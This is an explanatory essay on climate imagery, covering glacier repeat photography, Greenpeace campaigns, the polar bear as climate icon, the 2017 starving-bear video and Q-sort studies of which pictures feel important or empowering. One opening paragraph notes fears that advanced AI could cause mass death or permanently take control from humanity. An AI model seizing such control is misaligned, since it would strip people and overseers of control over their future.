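# Pictures of climate change, from polar bears to human faces, and the missing pictures of AI risk

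## Why is climate change hard to photograph?

Climate change is a lasting shift in the usual weather of a region or of the whole planet. The planet is now warming, mainly because people release carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases, mostly by burning coal, oil and gas. Newspapers, campaign groups and scientists have been looking for pictures of climate change since about 1990. They have used graphs, globes, chimneys, flooded streets, wind turbines, politicians at summits and, most famously, polar bears on shrinking ice. Researchers have since tested some of these pictures on volunteers to find out which make people feel that the problem matters and which make them feel able to do something about it.

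People who warn about advanced AI have a similar difficulty. Some of them fear that it could cause mass death or permanently take control away from humanity, and no photographs of either exist. Climate communicators faced this problem decades earlier, and researchers have studied how they handled it a good deal.

### A subject without an appearance

Climate is the average and usual spread of weather over a long period, which meteorologists normally set at thirty years. A photograph records a fraction of a second. It can show a hot afternoon or a dry reservoir, but it can't show that a town's afternoons are a degree warmer than they were two generations ago, because that comparison covers thousands of afternoons.

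The cause is no easier to show. Air with 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide, roughly the level before industry, looks exactly like air with today's level of more than 420. Photographs of chimneys show soot or water droplets, not carbon dioxide. *Rethinking data visualisation*, from the British charity Climate Outreach, notes that people can't sense extra carbon dioxide until they are close to suffocating. This is why Al Gore rode a hoist up beside his graph of the gas. *Visualizing Carbon Inequity and Climate Responsibility* (Vanderheiden, 2023) adds that many of the risks and many of the victims are also invisible.

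Floods, storms and heatwaves photograph well, but a picture of one can't show that climate change caused it, because such events also happened before humans began warming the planet. A reviewer of a book by Julie Doyle, a media scholar at the University of Brighton, wrote in Times Higher Education that storms and record temperatures "cannot be related unequivocally to changing climates". Scientists can now estimate how much warming raised the odds of a particular heatwave, but a photograph needs a caption to convey that estimate.

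### What a photograph adds to a claim

People who see a photograph of a cracking ice shelf feel less need to trust its source than people who read about the crack, because light from the crack itself made the picture. The geographer Saffron O'Neill (2017), in *Engaging with Climate Change Imagery*, calls pictures indexical, meaning that viewers often take them as a direct record of reality and forget that someone chose the angle and what to leave out.

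Pictures are also analogical, in her terms, which means that anyone who has seen the sun can recognise a picture of it, whereas the word "sun" means nothing to someone who doesn't know English. Pictures also have no grammar for stating a cause. A writer can say in one line that scientists expect more extreme heat. O'Neill suggests that conveying this in pictures would take a scientist working on a climate model, a graph of rising temperatures and a shimmering sun, and a viewer might still think that scientists were trying to alter the sun's output. A photograph can therefore show that something happened much better than it can show why, which explains a lot of the difficulty with climate pictures.

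A picture also suggests a reading of an issue, called a *visual frame*, through what it shows and what it leaves out. When news sites in Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands illustrated dangerous heatwaves with cheerful pictures, they used a frame that O'Neill (2025), in *Getting the Picture*, calls "fun in the sun", and left out the people most at risk from the heat. Viewers can also interpret the same picture differently. In the 1972 Apollo 17 photograph of the whole Earth, some people see a small and fragile home that they ought to look after, and others see a globe that humans have mastered.

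### One glacier, photographed twice

Repeat photography is the usual way around the problem of time. Someone takes a picture from the same spot and in the same direction as an earlier photographer, then sets the two pictures side by side. By 1910, geologists in Alaska were already comparing their own photographs with those of an 1899 expedition, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *See for yourself Alaska's disappearing glaciers then and now* (2016).

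A well-known pair of photographs shows Muir Glacier, in what is now Glacier Bay National Park in Alaska. William O. Field took the first on 13 August 1941, from a photo station he had set up that year on a ridge above the inlet. Bruce Molnia of the US Geological Survey took the second from the same station on 31 August 2004, according to the record in the National Snow and Ice Data Center's *Glacier Photograph Collection*. In the 1941 picture, ice fills the inlet. Molnia's *Repeat Photography of Alaskan Glaciers* gives its thickness at the centre of the view as more than 700 metres. In the 2004 picture, alder covers the ridge and Muir Glacier is out of view. It now lies about 7 kilometres to the northwest. Riggs Glacier, once its tributary, is still visible but much thinner.

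Anyone can see from the two photographs, without any training, that an enormous body of ice was there in 1941 and gone in 2004, but everything else has to come from the caption.

Two pictures of a glacier show where it started and ended, but not how its rate of retreat changed in between. Field took another picture from the same spot in August 1950, and by then the glacier had already retreated more than 3 kilometres. The National Park Service's *Repeat Photography* gives the distance as "almost two miles". The 1941 and 2004 pictures alone don't show that rapid early retreat.

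The cause of the melting is even harder to photograph. NASA's *Muir Glacier melt, Alaska*, which presents the same two photographs, describes a retreat "nearly two centuries long", and Molnia dates those two centuries to before 1941. That puts the start in the mid-1700s, well before people had burned enough coal to account for it. Human-made warming may well have driven the later part of the retreat, but the photographs would look the same if it had not, because glaciers respond to wetter and drier weather as well as to heat. The choice of glacier also matters. Someone who wanted to argue that the ice is fine could use Molnia's pictures of Lamplugh Glacier, in the same park, which show its front more than half a kilometre further forward in 2003 than in 1941.

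The evidence that warming is melting the world's glaciers comes from measurements of many glaciers and from temperature records. A single pair of photographs only illustrates that conclusion, so its limits are no reason to doubt it. The two views of Muir Inlet also don't show what anyone should do about warming, as neither contains a power station or a wind turbine.

Campaigners supply the missing parts in words. In 2004 the environmental group Greenpeace sent its ship *Arctic Sunrise* to Patagonia, at the southern tip of South America, to retake photographs from 1928. Greenpeace called the results "new visual evidence" of the impacts of climate change in the accompanying press release, *Climate Change* (2004). It blamed "our demand for oil, gas and coal" in the text of its web page on one of the glaciers, *Upsala Glacial Retreat, Argentina* (2004). Upsala was certainly shrinking fast. In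 *Inquietante retroceso del glaciar Upsala*, an article in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, an engineer who had studied the area's ice for more than half a century puts the loss at 9.4 kilometres in 50 years. But the article also raises the question of why the region's other two giant glaciers, Perito Moreno and Viedma, had stayed fairly stable over the same period. Then-and-now photographs of Perito Moreno would have given Greenpeace little evidence of retreat.

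### From graphs to ice

Photographs like these came late to the public argument about climate. *Visualizing climate change in the media*, a 2026 review of two decades of research by Bravo, Walter and colleagues, describes the early imagery as graphs, model simulations and projected futures, which did poorly in the news media. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published its first report in 1990. *Visuals*, a book chapter on the panel's graphics, reproduces one of the report's figures in the original greyscale. Most of the danger was still in the future, and only models could show it. Also in 1990, a former BBC environment correspondent complained that "you can't actually see global warming".

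That complaint appears in the most detailed account of the change, Doyle's (2007) *Picturing the Clima(c)tic*, which examines Greenpeace's public campaign material, mainly British, from 1994 onwards. The earliest item, *Climate Time Bomb*, had a glowing sun on the cover that reminded Doyle of a mushroom cloud. It presented 12 likely impacts, each with half a page of photograph and half a page of text. Some of the photographs, such as a wave, an insect in close-up and an empty beach, had no clear connection to the climate without the text. A flooded road and a house wrecked by a hurricane showed damage more plainly, but the text still had to link them to climate change, and it was full of "may be" and "could be". A report of April 1997 still relied on a red globe and a computer model's temperatures from 1860 to 2090.

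Also in 1997, a photographer travelling on the *Arctic Sunrise* took a picture of a long crack in the Larsen B ice shelf in Antarctica, with a small human figure for scale. Doyle treats this as the first photographic "evidence" of climate impacts (the quotation marks are hers). By July 1998 the crack dominated the cover of a Greenpeace report, and the group's photograph of a walrus stranded on melting ice was among the images the news media used most that year. Greenpeace then used polar bears in its campaign against Arctic oil, and from 2002 it turned to paired photographs of glaciers.

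Ice could be photographed long before 1997. More than forty years before *Climate Time Bomb*, Field had two pictures of Muir Glacier, which had lost 3 kilometres of ice between the first and the second. The difference by 1997 was probably the science around the pictures. In 1995 the IPCC concluded that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". The photographs owed much of their force to the graphs they replaced. After the IPCC's conclusion, an editor could print a picture of a cracked ice shelf as an example of something scientists had already established, which no editor could have done in 1950.

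Graphs also remained in use. The best known, the "hockey stick", shows Northern Hemisphere temperatures over the past thousand years as a long, nearly flat line with a sharp rise at the end. It became prominent with the IPCC's 2001 report. O'Neill counts it among the climate icons, along with the polar bear. A *climate icon* is a picture or subject so familiar that it stands for climate change without a caption. For example, an editor who puts a bear on a small ice floe next to a headline about emissions doesn't need to explain why it is there.

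### Doyle's argument about warning and proof

Doyle thinks that the pictures of ice, though powerful, left Greenpeace with a problem. The group had been trying since 1990 to warn people about a danger before it arrived, but it had built itself on photography as a way of "bearing witness" to damage. A photograph can show only what has already happened, or "what has been", a phrase Doyle borrows from the French critic Roland Barthes. Climate change can therefore be photographed only once it has begun to do harm, when it is too late to prevent that harm. In a companion chapter, *Seeing the Climate*, Doyle writes that visual persuasion in environmental campaigning had reached "a crisis point". In 2007 she advised spending less effort on proving climate change by visible means and more on persuading the public that some environmental problems cannot be seen.

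The strongest version of the argument that photographs come too late goes too far. Warming does its damage gradually, so a crack photographed in 1997 came too late for that piece of ice but before most of the warming that models projected for the following century. Doyle herself describes how the photographs of ice freed Greenpeace to talk about solutions. In 1998 it put a wind turbine on a cover, and its 2001 campaign against the oil company Esso used no pictures of damage. The argument is stronger for a harm that arrives all at once, with no small early instance to photograph.

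Her evidence comes from leaflets and reports she found on visits to Greenpeace UK, which kept no systematic archive, from interviews with a campaigner and a picture editor, and from her own years as a volunteer. These sources are good evidence of what Greenpeace printed and why, but they cannot show how the pictures affected the people who saw them. She links the Antarctic photographs to governments' growing acknowledgement of climate change, citing the Kyoto Protocol, the emissions treaty of December 1997, but she has little evidence for the link beyond the dates.

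But researchers can measure some of the effects on viewers that worry her. She writes that polar pictures have a "distancing effect", because they show the trouble happening to animals in a remote region. *Psychological distance* is how far away something feels in time or space, how unlikely it seems, or how different from oneself the people affected seem. Someone in Brighton who looks at a walrus on an Arctic floe may accept that the ice is melting and still feel that it is happening to other creatures far away.

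Doyle also suspects that beautiful photographs of loss make the loss look inevitable and leave people feeling powerless. Feeling powerless is different from not caring, so it helps to define two terms. *Salience* is the feeling that an issue is important, as when a reader sees the picture of Larsen B and thinks that this is serious. *Self-efficacy*, or efficacy for short, is the feeling that one can do something about the issue, as when a householder sees a photograph of a neighbour insulating a loft and thinks she could do that too. O'Neill has people rank pictures separately against the statements "this picture makes me feel climate change is important" and "this picture makes me feel that I can do something about climate change".

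## How did the polar bear come to stand for climate change?

Of the subjects that campaigners and editors tried, the polar bear became the standard picture of climate change. In the mid-1990s, a published photograph of a polar bear most likely illustrated an article about polar bears. By the end of the 2000s, editors were putting such photographs beside articles that had nothing to do with Arctic wildlife.

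### Three stages in one magazine

National Geographic printed photographs of polar bears before, during and after this change, so its back issues are a good record of it. In *Bearing Witness?*, Born (2018) studied 72 of these photographs, published between 1992 and 2012. She sorted them into types, such as "Family Idyll" and "Lost Bears", chose a typical picture of each type, and interpreted it first without its caption and then with it.

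Until about 2004, the bears in the magazine's photographs looked a lot like people. In one from January 1998, a bear lies on the ice with its neck on its paws, looking calm and perhaps a little sad. Others from those years show mothers with cubs, or bears play-fighting. The articles hardly mentioned climate change. The January 1998 article describes a researcher who "wonders" whether a changing climate might be one reason the bears were losing weight, and an article from 2000 mentions warming only in passing. But in February 2004 the magazine's writer treated warming as a fact, and another article in the same issue tied it to burning fossil fuels.

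The pictures then began to show more of the bears' surroundings. In "Refuge in White", from December 2005, a mother shelters two cubs in the snow, with a treetop behind them and colder colours than before. Landscapes and other Arctic animals appear alongside the bears, and the text describes how they are affected when the ice breaks up earlier. According to Born, this is where the magazine linked the bears to an endangered Arctic.

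After 2005 the family scenes practically disappear. Pictures of bears in obvious danger start in 2007, and bears adrift on pieces of ice become a regular theme. In a June 2007 picture by Paul Nicklen, two bears seem trapped on floating ice, and the caption says that bears must swim further as the ice disappears. Born calls the bears of this last stage ambassadors of a threatened ecosystem. She thinks the early pictures made it easier for readers to pity bears on a floe, because readers had spent years seeing them as affectionate mothers.

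She also describes the floe picture as "connotatively right but denotatively misleading". The loss of sea ice does threaten polar bears, but a bear on a floe is in no immediate danger, so a viewer who thinks the photograph shows an animal about to drown has misread it.

The three stages are one researcher's interpretation of one magazine, and she tested it in discussion with colleagues. They describe what the editors printed, and we can only guess whether readers' feelings changed in the same way. The dates also suggest that National Geographic followed others as much as it led them. Its pictures of lost bears became common only from 2007, after a polar bear had already appeared on the cover of Time.

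### From a research paper to the Endangered Species Act

Biologists understood the danger to polar bears years before most editors took an interest. The bears hunt ringed seals from the sea ice and get two thirds of their energy for the year in late spring and early summer, according to Carbon Brief's *Polar bears and climate change*. If the ice breaks up earlier and forms later, they have less time to hunt and must fast for longer. Thin bears then have fewer cubs. *Body condition among Svalbard Polar bears Ursus maritimus* (Aars, Ieno and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier fieldwork in western Hudson Bay, where females that weighed less than 189 kilograms in autumn produced no cubs the following spring.

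Andrew Derocher, a biologist now at the University of Alberta, helped write a 1993 paper on polar bears that warned of lost habitat, fewer births and more conflict with people. The news media took little notice. In 2004 he helped write another, which concluded that the bears were unlikely to survive if the sea ice disappeared completely. "That one kind of went crazy," he told the environmental magazine Grist. Its history of the symbol covers these years in detail.

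The second paper came out at a better moment, a few months before scientists published the Arctic Climate Impact Assessment, an 1,800-page report on the damage warming was already doing in the region. American senators, including John McCain and Hillary Clinton, had visited the Arctic island of Svalbard that summer in anticipation of the report. McCain told a Senate committee afterwards that the word "Arctic" comes from the Greek for the country of the Great Bear, and asked whether the place would need a new name if the polar bear became extinct.

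In 2005, environmental groups petitioned George W. Bush's administration to list the polar bear as threatened under the Endangered Species Act. The law requires officials to decide such petitions on the scientific evidence alone. Born describes the petition as a deliberate attempt to confront the administration with climate science and eventually make it admit that warming was real. The officials missed deadlines and the groups sued. Kassie Siegel, a lawyer at the Center for Biological Diversity, told Grist that each win "ratcheted up the pressure". She also said that making the bear the symbol of climate change was "the furthest thing from our minds". The two accounts seem compatible, since a lawyer can choose an animal because its case is strong without intending to make it a symbol.

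In 2006, while the petition was still pending, the bear reached a mass audience twice. *Time* put a stranded polar bear on the cover of its global warming issue that April, with the words "Be worried. Be very worried." In *An Inconvenient Truth*, the film of Al Gore's slideshow, a computer-animated bear swims through open water and tries to climb onto a piece of ice, which cracks. Animation let the film-makers show cause and effect within a few seconds, in a scene that a photographer would have had to wait a long time to capture.

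Interior Secretary Dirk Kempthorne listed the polar bear as threatened in May 2008, and his department released videos of healthy bears with the announcement. President Bush said that year that the act was "never meant to regulate global climate change", which O'Neill quotes to show how political the bear had become. Campaigners had used a decision about one species to force an argument about the world's energy supply, and their opponents soon began using the bear too.

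### Why a bear and not a fish

The polar cod deserves to be the symbol at least as much as the polar bear does. It is the most abundant fish in the Arctic, warming threatens it, and the region's seals, whales and birds depend on it. But Derocher told Grist that "nobody wants to snuggle up to a little fluffy polar cod doll."

Born traces the polar bear's appeal to the teddy bear, a toy that had been popular for a century and was named after President Theodore Roosevelt, who spared a bear on a hunt. The polar bear had a fierce reputation until the 1980s, when scientists and their equipment began to appear as the protectors of a vulnerable animal. Coca-Cola's advertisements and the *Little Polar Bear* children's books added to its appeal. None of this had anything to do with the climate, but it meant that campaigners in 2005 could count on public sympathy for the polar bear that did not exist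 for the cod.

People sympathise with pandas too, but the polar bear also has a simple physical connection to warming, which Barbara Nielsen (2023), in *The Polar Bear as a Climate Icon*, calls "an easy and poignant concept to grasp". Nielsen works for a polar bear charity and has an interest in the answer, but she is surely right on this point. Heat melts the ice the bear lives on, so a photograph of a bear on a small floe comes closer than most to showing a cause. The Arctic was also warming much faster than the rest of the planet, which made its animals early candidates for a symbol of climate change.

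Born points out that the pictures show no people, although people live in the Arctic and polar bears are part of their lives, and no trace of the industries that produce the emissions. The pictures also set the problem far from where most viewers live. Audiences have reacted to the bears with both affection and boredom.

### When the picture means the issue

In 2022 O'Neill proposed the term *visual metonym* for a picture that has come to mean the issue itself. In speech, a metonym is a word that stands for something closely connected with it, as when someone says the kettle is boiling and means the water. Brigitte Nerlich gives this example in *It's an icon, it's a symbol*, a Making Science Public blog post she wrote after O'Neill asked her what to call the bears. She also recalls a German passenger on a flight into Heathrow in 1997, during the crisis over the cattle disease BSE, who pointed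 down at a cow and said to his wife, "Look: BSE!", though he had no reason to think that cow was ill.

A climate icon only has to identify the topic, while a visual metonym also comes to represent the disputes about it, so people argue about climate science and policy by arguing about bears. O'Neill divides the history into a "polar bear" period from the 1990s to the mid-2000s, a short "political bear" period around the disputes of the mid-2000s, and a "climate bear" period since then, in which the picture often means climate change and nothing else. She draws on a collection of bear images from politics, science, news, protest and art. The collection is very good evidence of how people used the image, but it can't measure what viewers thought or felt.

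Polar bears never dominated newspaper pictures of climate change. O'Neill cites a study of thirty years of American print coverage in which effects on polar animals and landscapes of every kind made up 6% of the climate pictures, far behind politics and government. In her own count of newspaper pictures from 2001 to 2009, bears appeared sporadically before 2005 and more often afterwards, mostly in two British papers, the Daily Mail and the Daily Telegraph. They stayed rare in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, although the Time cover, the Gore film and the listing were all American. The bear probably became a symbol more through magazine covers, films, advertisements and people in bear costumes than through the daily news.

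The number of polar bear pictures is also an imperfect measure of alarm about climate change, because the right-leaning Mail and Telegraph began to print bears as a joke in 2007. The Telegraph illustrated a column against "doomsday scenarios" with a winking bear, captioned as a sceptic "weighing up the evidence for climate change". In 2008 the Mail put a prize-winning photograph of a bear clinging to a small floe beside the headline "Don't panic (much)".

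The researcher Warren Pearce suggested to Nerlich, in a discussion she reports in Making Science Public, that for advocates the bear is a visible part of a much larger thing that people can't see. For critics, he suggested, debunking the worry about bears can stand in for an attack on climate science in general. The journal Science gave critics an opportunity in 2010, when it published a letter in which climate scientists defended the integrity of their field. Nothing in the letter depended on polar bears, but the editors illustrated it with a photograph of one, which turned out to be a digital fake. They replaced the picture, but as O'Neill recounts, it had already caused a significant controversy.

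### The starving bear of Somerset Island

In the summer of 2017 Nicklen, who had taken the 2007 floe photograph, spotted an emaciated polar bear at an isolated cove on Somerset Island in the Canadian Arctic. He called in a team from SeaLegacy, the ocean conservation group he had founded with the photographer Cristina Mittermeier. Mittermeier (2018) recalls in *Starving-Polar-Bear Photographer Recalls What Went Wrong* that the bear lay "like an abandoned rug" and didn't move for almost an hour. It then got up and walked slowly to some empty fuel drums to look for food. Nicklen filmed and Mittermeier took photographs. The bear swam off around a bend in the shore, and they never saw it again.

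Nobody examined the bear, so nobody knows why it was starving. It might have been ill, injured or old. Starvation is the main cause of death among wild polar bears in any case, as Steven Amstrup of Polar Bears International pointed out in *National Geographic video of starving polar bear should have clarified uncertain link*, Science Feedback's review of the story by scientists.

Nicklen posted the video on Instagram with the words "This is what starvation looks like". He wrote about the possible extinction of the species and urged people to cut their carbon footprint, but he didn't say that climate change had starved this bear. National Geographic published the video in December 2017 with added subtitles. The first line, "This is what climate change looks like", presented climate change as the cause of the bear's condition, and the words "climate change" were in the magazine's trademark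 yellow.

The video became the most viewed in the history of the magazine's website. Mittermeier gives SeaLegacy's estimate that the footage "reached" 2.5 billion people, which would be a third of humanity. Such figures usually add up the audiences of every outlet that ran a story, whether or not anyone watched. The magazine's own YouTube copy had about 1.6 million views by the following summer. Fox News' *Photographer behind viral image of starving polar bear raises questions* turned the estimate into 2.5 billion people who "saw" the footage. Even a small fraction of that number would be an enormous audience for a video of one sick animal.

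National Geographic changed the subtitle on 1 June 2018 and published Mittermeier's account in its August issue. In an editor's note, the magazine admitted that it "went too far in drawing a definitive connection" between climate change and this bear, but restated that science has established a strong connection between melting sea ice and dying polar bears. Mittermeier wrote that she and Nicklen had been looking for "a picture that foretold the future", but the photograph showed only a starving bear, so any link to the future had to come from the caption.

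Amstrup had warned that the omission could "become a target of global warming deniers", and by the end of July conservative outlets had taken up the correction. The Blaze's *Photographer behind viral images of starving polar bear questions liberal climate change* used her admission that one caption about one bear was wrong to present her as doubting the "narrative" itself. She had expressed no such doubt. Her article opens with the sentence "Climate change kills slowly and by proxy" and ends with a promise to go on publishing such scenes.

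Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who don't doubt climate change. Leo Ikakhik, a polar bear monitor in the Canadian territory of Nunavut, had suspected from the start that the bear was sick, old or injured. Madeleine Redfern, the mayor of Iqaluit, the territory's capital, objected that even the correction left out the Inuit, who live alongside the bears and eat them. She said in Radio Canada International's *National Geographic polar bear apology proves colonialist attitudes towards Inuit remain* (2018) that such stories influence policy "to the detriment of Inuit". Derocher says in the Irish Examiner's *Why it may be time to stop using the polar bear* that the symbol has also created tension between biologists and Inuit hunters. The two groups used to have a good relationship, he says, but many hunters he knows think the bears will cope with warming.

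### Counting the bears

The most durable attack on the symbol is the claim that there are more polar bears than ever, which is partly true. Hunters had seriously depleted the bears by the 1960s, and numbers grew after governments began to regulate hunting in 1973, as Derocher accepts in *Separating fact from fiction*. But a recovery from hunting is very little evidence of what will happen to the bears when the ice goes. Derocher adds that large areas remain unstudied, which makes any global trend uncertain, so a confident claim that the total is rising is no better founded than a confident claim that it is falling.

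The IUCN Polar Bear Specialist Group, whose scientists advise the five countries where polar bears live, divides the animals into 20 subpopulations in its *2024 Status Report*. It rates three as likely decreasing, five as likely stable and two as likely increasing, and has too little data to judge the other ten. It gives a world total of 22,000 to 31,000 bears, from a study published in 2016, and names the loss of sea ice as the main challenge to their conservation this century. The international Red List of threatened species classifies polar bears as "vulnerable", which means they face a high risk of extinction in the wild.

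Both sides can cite a subpopulation that supports their case. In the southern Beaufort Sea, off Alaska and north-western Canada, numbers have fallen by an estimated 25–50% since monitoring began in the late 1960s, according to *Measuring polar bear health using allostatic load*. Around Svalbard, Aars and colleagues measured adult bears they caught each spring between 1992 and 2019. The ice season there shortened by more than two months from 1995 to 2019, and the team, which included Derocher, expected to find thinner bears. The bears got thinner until about 2000, but then got fatter for two decades.

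The researchers offer several possible reasons. Seals may crowd together when ice is scarce, which would make them easier to catch. The bears also eat reindeer, birds' eggs and the carcasses of whales and walruses. And the population may still be recovering from hunting, which Norway stopped in 1973. If so, the bears have food to spare for now, and their condition could drop suddenly when they no longer do. The researchers expect the Svalbard bears to suffer in the near future. They also warn against applying results from one region to another, a caution that applies to bad results as much as good ones.

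Specialists also disagree about how precisely anyone can trace the harm to polar bears back to greenhouse gas emissions. Amstrup and a colleague have tried to link emissions directly to cub survival. In *Model sensitivity limits attribution of greenhouse gas emissions*, other scientists reply that models based only on sea-ice concentration are probably too simple for this. The dispute is about method, and neither side doubts that bears need ice.

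The evidence that people are warming the planet comes from thermometers, oceans, ice sheets and the physics of carbon dioxide, so none of these findings affects it. Someone who has followed that evidence can read about the Svalbard bears without changing their view of the climate. But to someone who knows climate change mainly as the thing that starves polar bears, the Svalbard bears appear to be evidence against it. Campaigners can't really call this inference unfair, because the 2005 petition relied on the same link in the other direction, so that an official who conceded that the bears were in danger would have to concede the warming too.

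## Which pictures make climate change feel important, and which make people feel able to act?

Editors and campaigners settled on the polar bear with very little evidence about how it affected viewers. The best-known tests of climate pictures came later. They used a *Q-sort*, in which people rank a set of cards or pictures against one statement and a researcher compares the whole rankings. O'Neill and three colleagues used this method to find out which newspaper pictures make climate change feel important and which make people feel able to do something about it. They concluded that hardly any picture does both. O'Neill still teaches this, so the strength of the evidence matters.

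### How a Q-sort works

In a Q-sort, everyone arranges the same pictures on the same grid, which has a fixed number of places in each column from "least" to "most". Every picture has to go somewhere, so people have to choose between them. If they marked each picture out of ten instead, some people would give almost everything a seven, and researchers couldn't tell which pictures moved them. The grid has few places at the two ends and many in the middle, so people only need to think hard about the pictures they react to strongly. O'Neill prints the pictures in colour at postcard size, laminates them and has people lay them out on an A0 sheet (nearly 1.2 metres long). Researchers usually use Q-sorts to study written opinions, but by 2001 some had tried them with landscape photographs of Kaikoura, New Zealand.

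An invented example shows the arithmetic. Ann and Ben each sort nine pictures by how important each picture makes climate change feel. Their grid has one place at −2, two at −1, three at 0, two at 1 and one at 2. Ann then sorts the pictures again by how much each makes her feel able to act.

| Picture | Ann: important | Ben: important | Squared difference | Ann: able to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
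| Flood | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Melting ice | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Polar bear | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Smokestack | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Temperature graph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic jam | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Solar panels | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Loft insulation | −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Politician | −2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

Every sort on this grid uses the same nine numbers, which add up to zero and whose squares add up to 12. The correlation, r, which measures agreement on a scale from −1 to 1, is therefore the sum of the products of the two people's placings, divided by 12. If D is the sum of the squared differences between their placings, then D is 24 minus twice the sum of the products, so r = 1 − D/24. For Ann and Ben, D is 6, which gives r = 1 − 6/24 = 0.75, so they agree fairly closely. Identical sorts give D = 0 and r = 1, and a complete reversal gives D = 48 and r = −1.

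The researcher calculates r for every pair of people, then uses a statistical technique called factor analysis to find groups of people who sorted in similar ways. Each group's typical sort counts as a shared view of the subject. A Q study can work with a few dozen people because its purpose is to find out which views exist. It can't measure how much of the public holds each view.

The same formula can compare Ann's two sorts with each other. Here D is 28 and r is about −0.17, a weak correlation, even though two pictures move a long way. The flood drops from the top of her first ranking to near the bottom of her second, and the loft insulation rises from near the bottom to the top. The politician comes last both times, which pulls the correlation back up towards zero. An overall figure can hide moves like these, so researchers also look at where individual pictures land.

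A sort also records only comparisons. Ann put the flood picture at −1 in her second sort because it made her feel less able to act than six other pictures did. The grid would look the same whether the picture left her feeling slightly more able to act than before or slightly less.

### Newspaper pictures in Melbourne, Norwich and Boulder

O'Neill, Boykoff and colleagues (2013), in *On the use of imagery for climate change engagement*, held workshops in Melbourne, Australia; Norwich, England; and Boulder, Colorado. Participants sorted photographs that a reader might have seen beside a climate story, drawn from a systematic count of what newspapers in the three countries had printed (a content analysis). Everyone sorted the pictures twice, once by how important they made climate change feel (salience) and once by how able to act they made people feel (efficacy).

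The participants agreed surprisingly closely, both within each city and across the three cities. The table shows where the main pictures ranked, with details from O'Neill's later review of the research.

| Picture | Salience | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| Flood from the air, melting ice sheet, cracked ground, coral reef, deforestation | High | Low |
| Polar bear | Fairly high | Not high |
| Temperature graph like the "hockey stick" | Fairly high | Little effect |
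| Solar panels, wind farm, electric car, traffic jam | Little effect | High |
| Politicians and celebrities | Very low | Low in Melbourne |

Pictures of polar bears worked reasonably well at making climate change feel important, as campaigners wanted in 2005, but they did nothing to make people feel that they could help. A graph of rising temperatures had much the same effect, so people don't seem to need an appealing animal to feel that the problem matters.

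The traffic jam is unusual among the efficacy pictures because it shows part of the cause of climate change and no solution. It still ranked high for efficacy, especially in Norwich and Melbourne, most likely because people recognised something they do themselves and could do less of. A picture of home insulation was also very effective, especially among the Americans, and a picture of red meat had a weaker effect of the same kind. All three pictures relate to ordinary household decisions. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because a wind farm fits this description less well, since few people can build one.

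Newspapers rarely printed the pictures that people found most encouraging. In a count of climate pictures from 2011 in the same three countries, O'Neill found a politician in 28% of them and energy futures, such as solar panels and wind farms, in fewer than 7%. Editors have good reason to print the prime minister's face beside a report on a parliamentary vote on emissions, because it illustrates the story, but a campaign group that uses the same picture in a leaflet is probably wasting the space.

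The finding on politicians may depend on what they are doing in the picture. In an American study by Stacy Rebich-Hespanha, a photograph of international leaders signing an agreement produced positive emotions. O'Neill suggests that people may respond differently to leaders working on climate policy than to a head-and-shoulders picture with no context. But emotion and salience are different measures, and a reader can feel pleased about a treaty without feeling that the problem has become more pressing.

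O'Neill and colleagues write that pictures of climate impacts "undermine" self-efficacy. The rankings alone support only the weaker claim that these pictures made people feel less able to act than the other pictures did. Participants had to rank something low, and a flood is an obvious candidate when it is sorted alongside solar panels and insulation. The researchers also gathered qualitative evidence in the workshops, which may justify the word "undermine".

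### The same test in Germany, Austria and Switzerland

Julia Metag and four colleagues repeated the study in Germany, Austria and Switzerland in 2014 and 2015. According to the University of Zurich project page *Perception of Climate Change Visuals*, 75 people sorted pictures by how important they made climate change feel and by how able to act they made people feel.

Metag's team published the results in 2016, and they closely matched the earlier ones. People again associated pictures of impacts with salience, and pictures of renewable energy and transport with efficacy. The polar bear again ranked high for salience and low for efficacy. Pictures of politicians ranked low for both, whereas in the 2013 study they had reduced efficacy only among the Australians. A picture of a fuel pump now also made people feel able to act, and meat did slightly better than before. The pictures that the media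 use most often again seldom produced either feeling.

Researchers in this field seldom repeat each other's work, but here two teams found the same pattern across six countries, using broadly similar pictures. O'Neill has also run the exercise with students and other groups, and reports that the rankings are always much the same. She thinks this makes sense because picture agencies such as Getty Images operate internationally. If editors in Zurich and Melbourne buy from the same catalogue, their readers will learn to interpret climate pictures in the same way.

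That explanation also limits how widely the result applies. All six countries are rich and Western, and most of their people have seen climate disasters mainly in the news. Neither team tested anyone in a country like Bangladesh, where someone who has moved her family to a cyclone shelter may look at a picture of a flooded village and think of several things she could do. Bravo and colleagues identified 118 relevant publications for their review and found that the field has mainly studied Western countries.

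A later Dutch study, Hahn and Berkers's *Visualizing climate change* (2020), used a Q-sort to compare photographs with other kinds of picture. It tested whether artists' versions of climate data, such as a watercolour landscape whose outline follows a temperature graph, make the issue feel important. According to Hahn's thesis, on which the article is based, the study used 25 pictures of five kinds, and each kind covered the same five themes, all of them problems. Photographs were the most effective, followed by digital art, cartoons, ordinary graphs and, last, the artists' data pictures. Because each kind covered the same themes, the difference can't come from the subject, which suggests that photographs themselves have some advantage. But only 11 people took part, and they sorted the pictures only for salience, so the study didn't measure which ones make people feel able to act.

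### Does fear put people off?

If pictures of floods and cracked earth leave people feeling helpless, a campaign built on frightening pictures could be a mistake. *Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009) had already argued this from two studies, one of pictures and one of climate icons. Frightening images had "much potential" for attracting attention but were generally poor at getting people personally involved. Smokestacks provoked especially strong negative emotions, and dramatic pictures of this kind could also distance people from the issue and leave them feeling overwhelmed or helpless. The images that involved people most were unthreatening and connected to their everyday feelings and concerns.

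O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole's paper has been very influential, with 1,238 citations in the Scopus database by the University of East Anglia's count. Its title is blunter than its findings, though, because fear did make people look in these studies. That may be enough for a charity that wants passers-by to stop at a poster.

Pictures can also fail for reasons other than fear. In a 2009 British workshop study by O'Neill and the geographer Mike Hulme, participants rated the polar bear the least relevant of six climate icons. Many were still very attached to it, while others found it such a cliché that they lost interest. Neither group seems to have been frightened by it.

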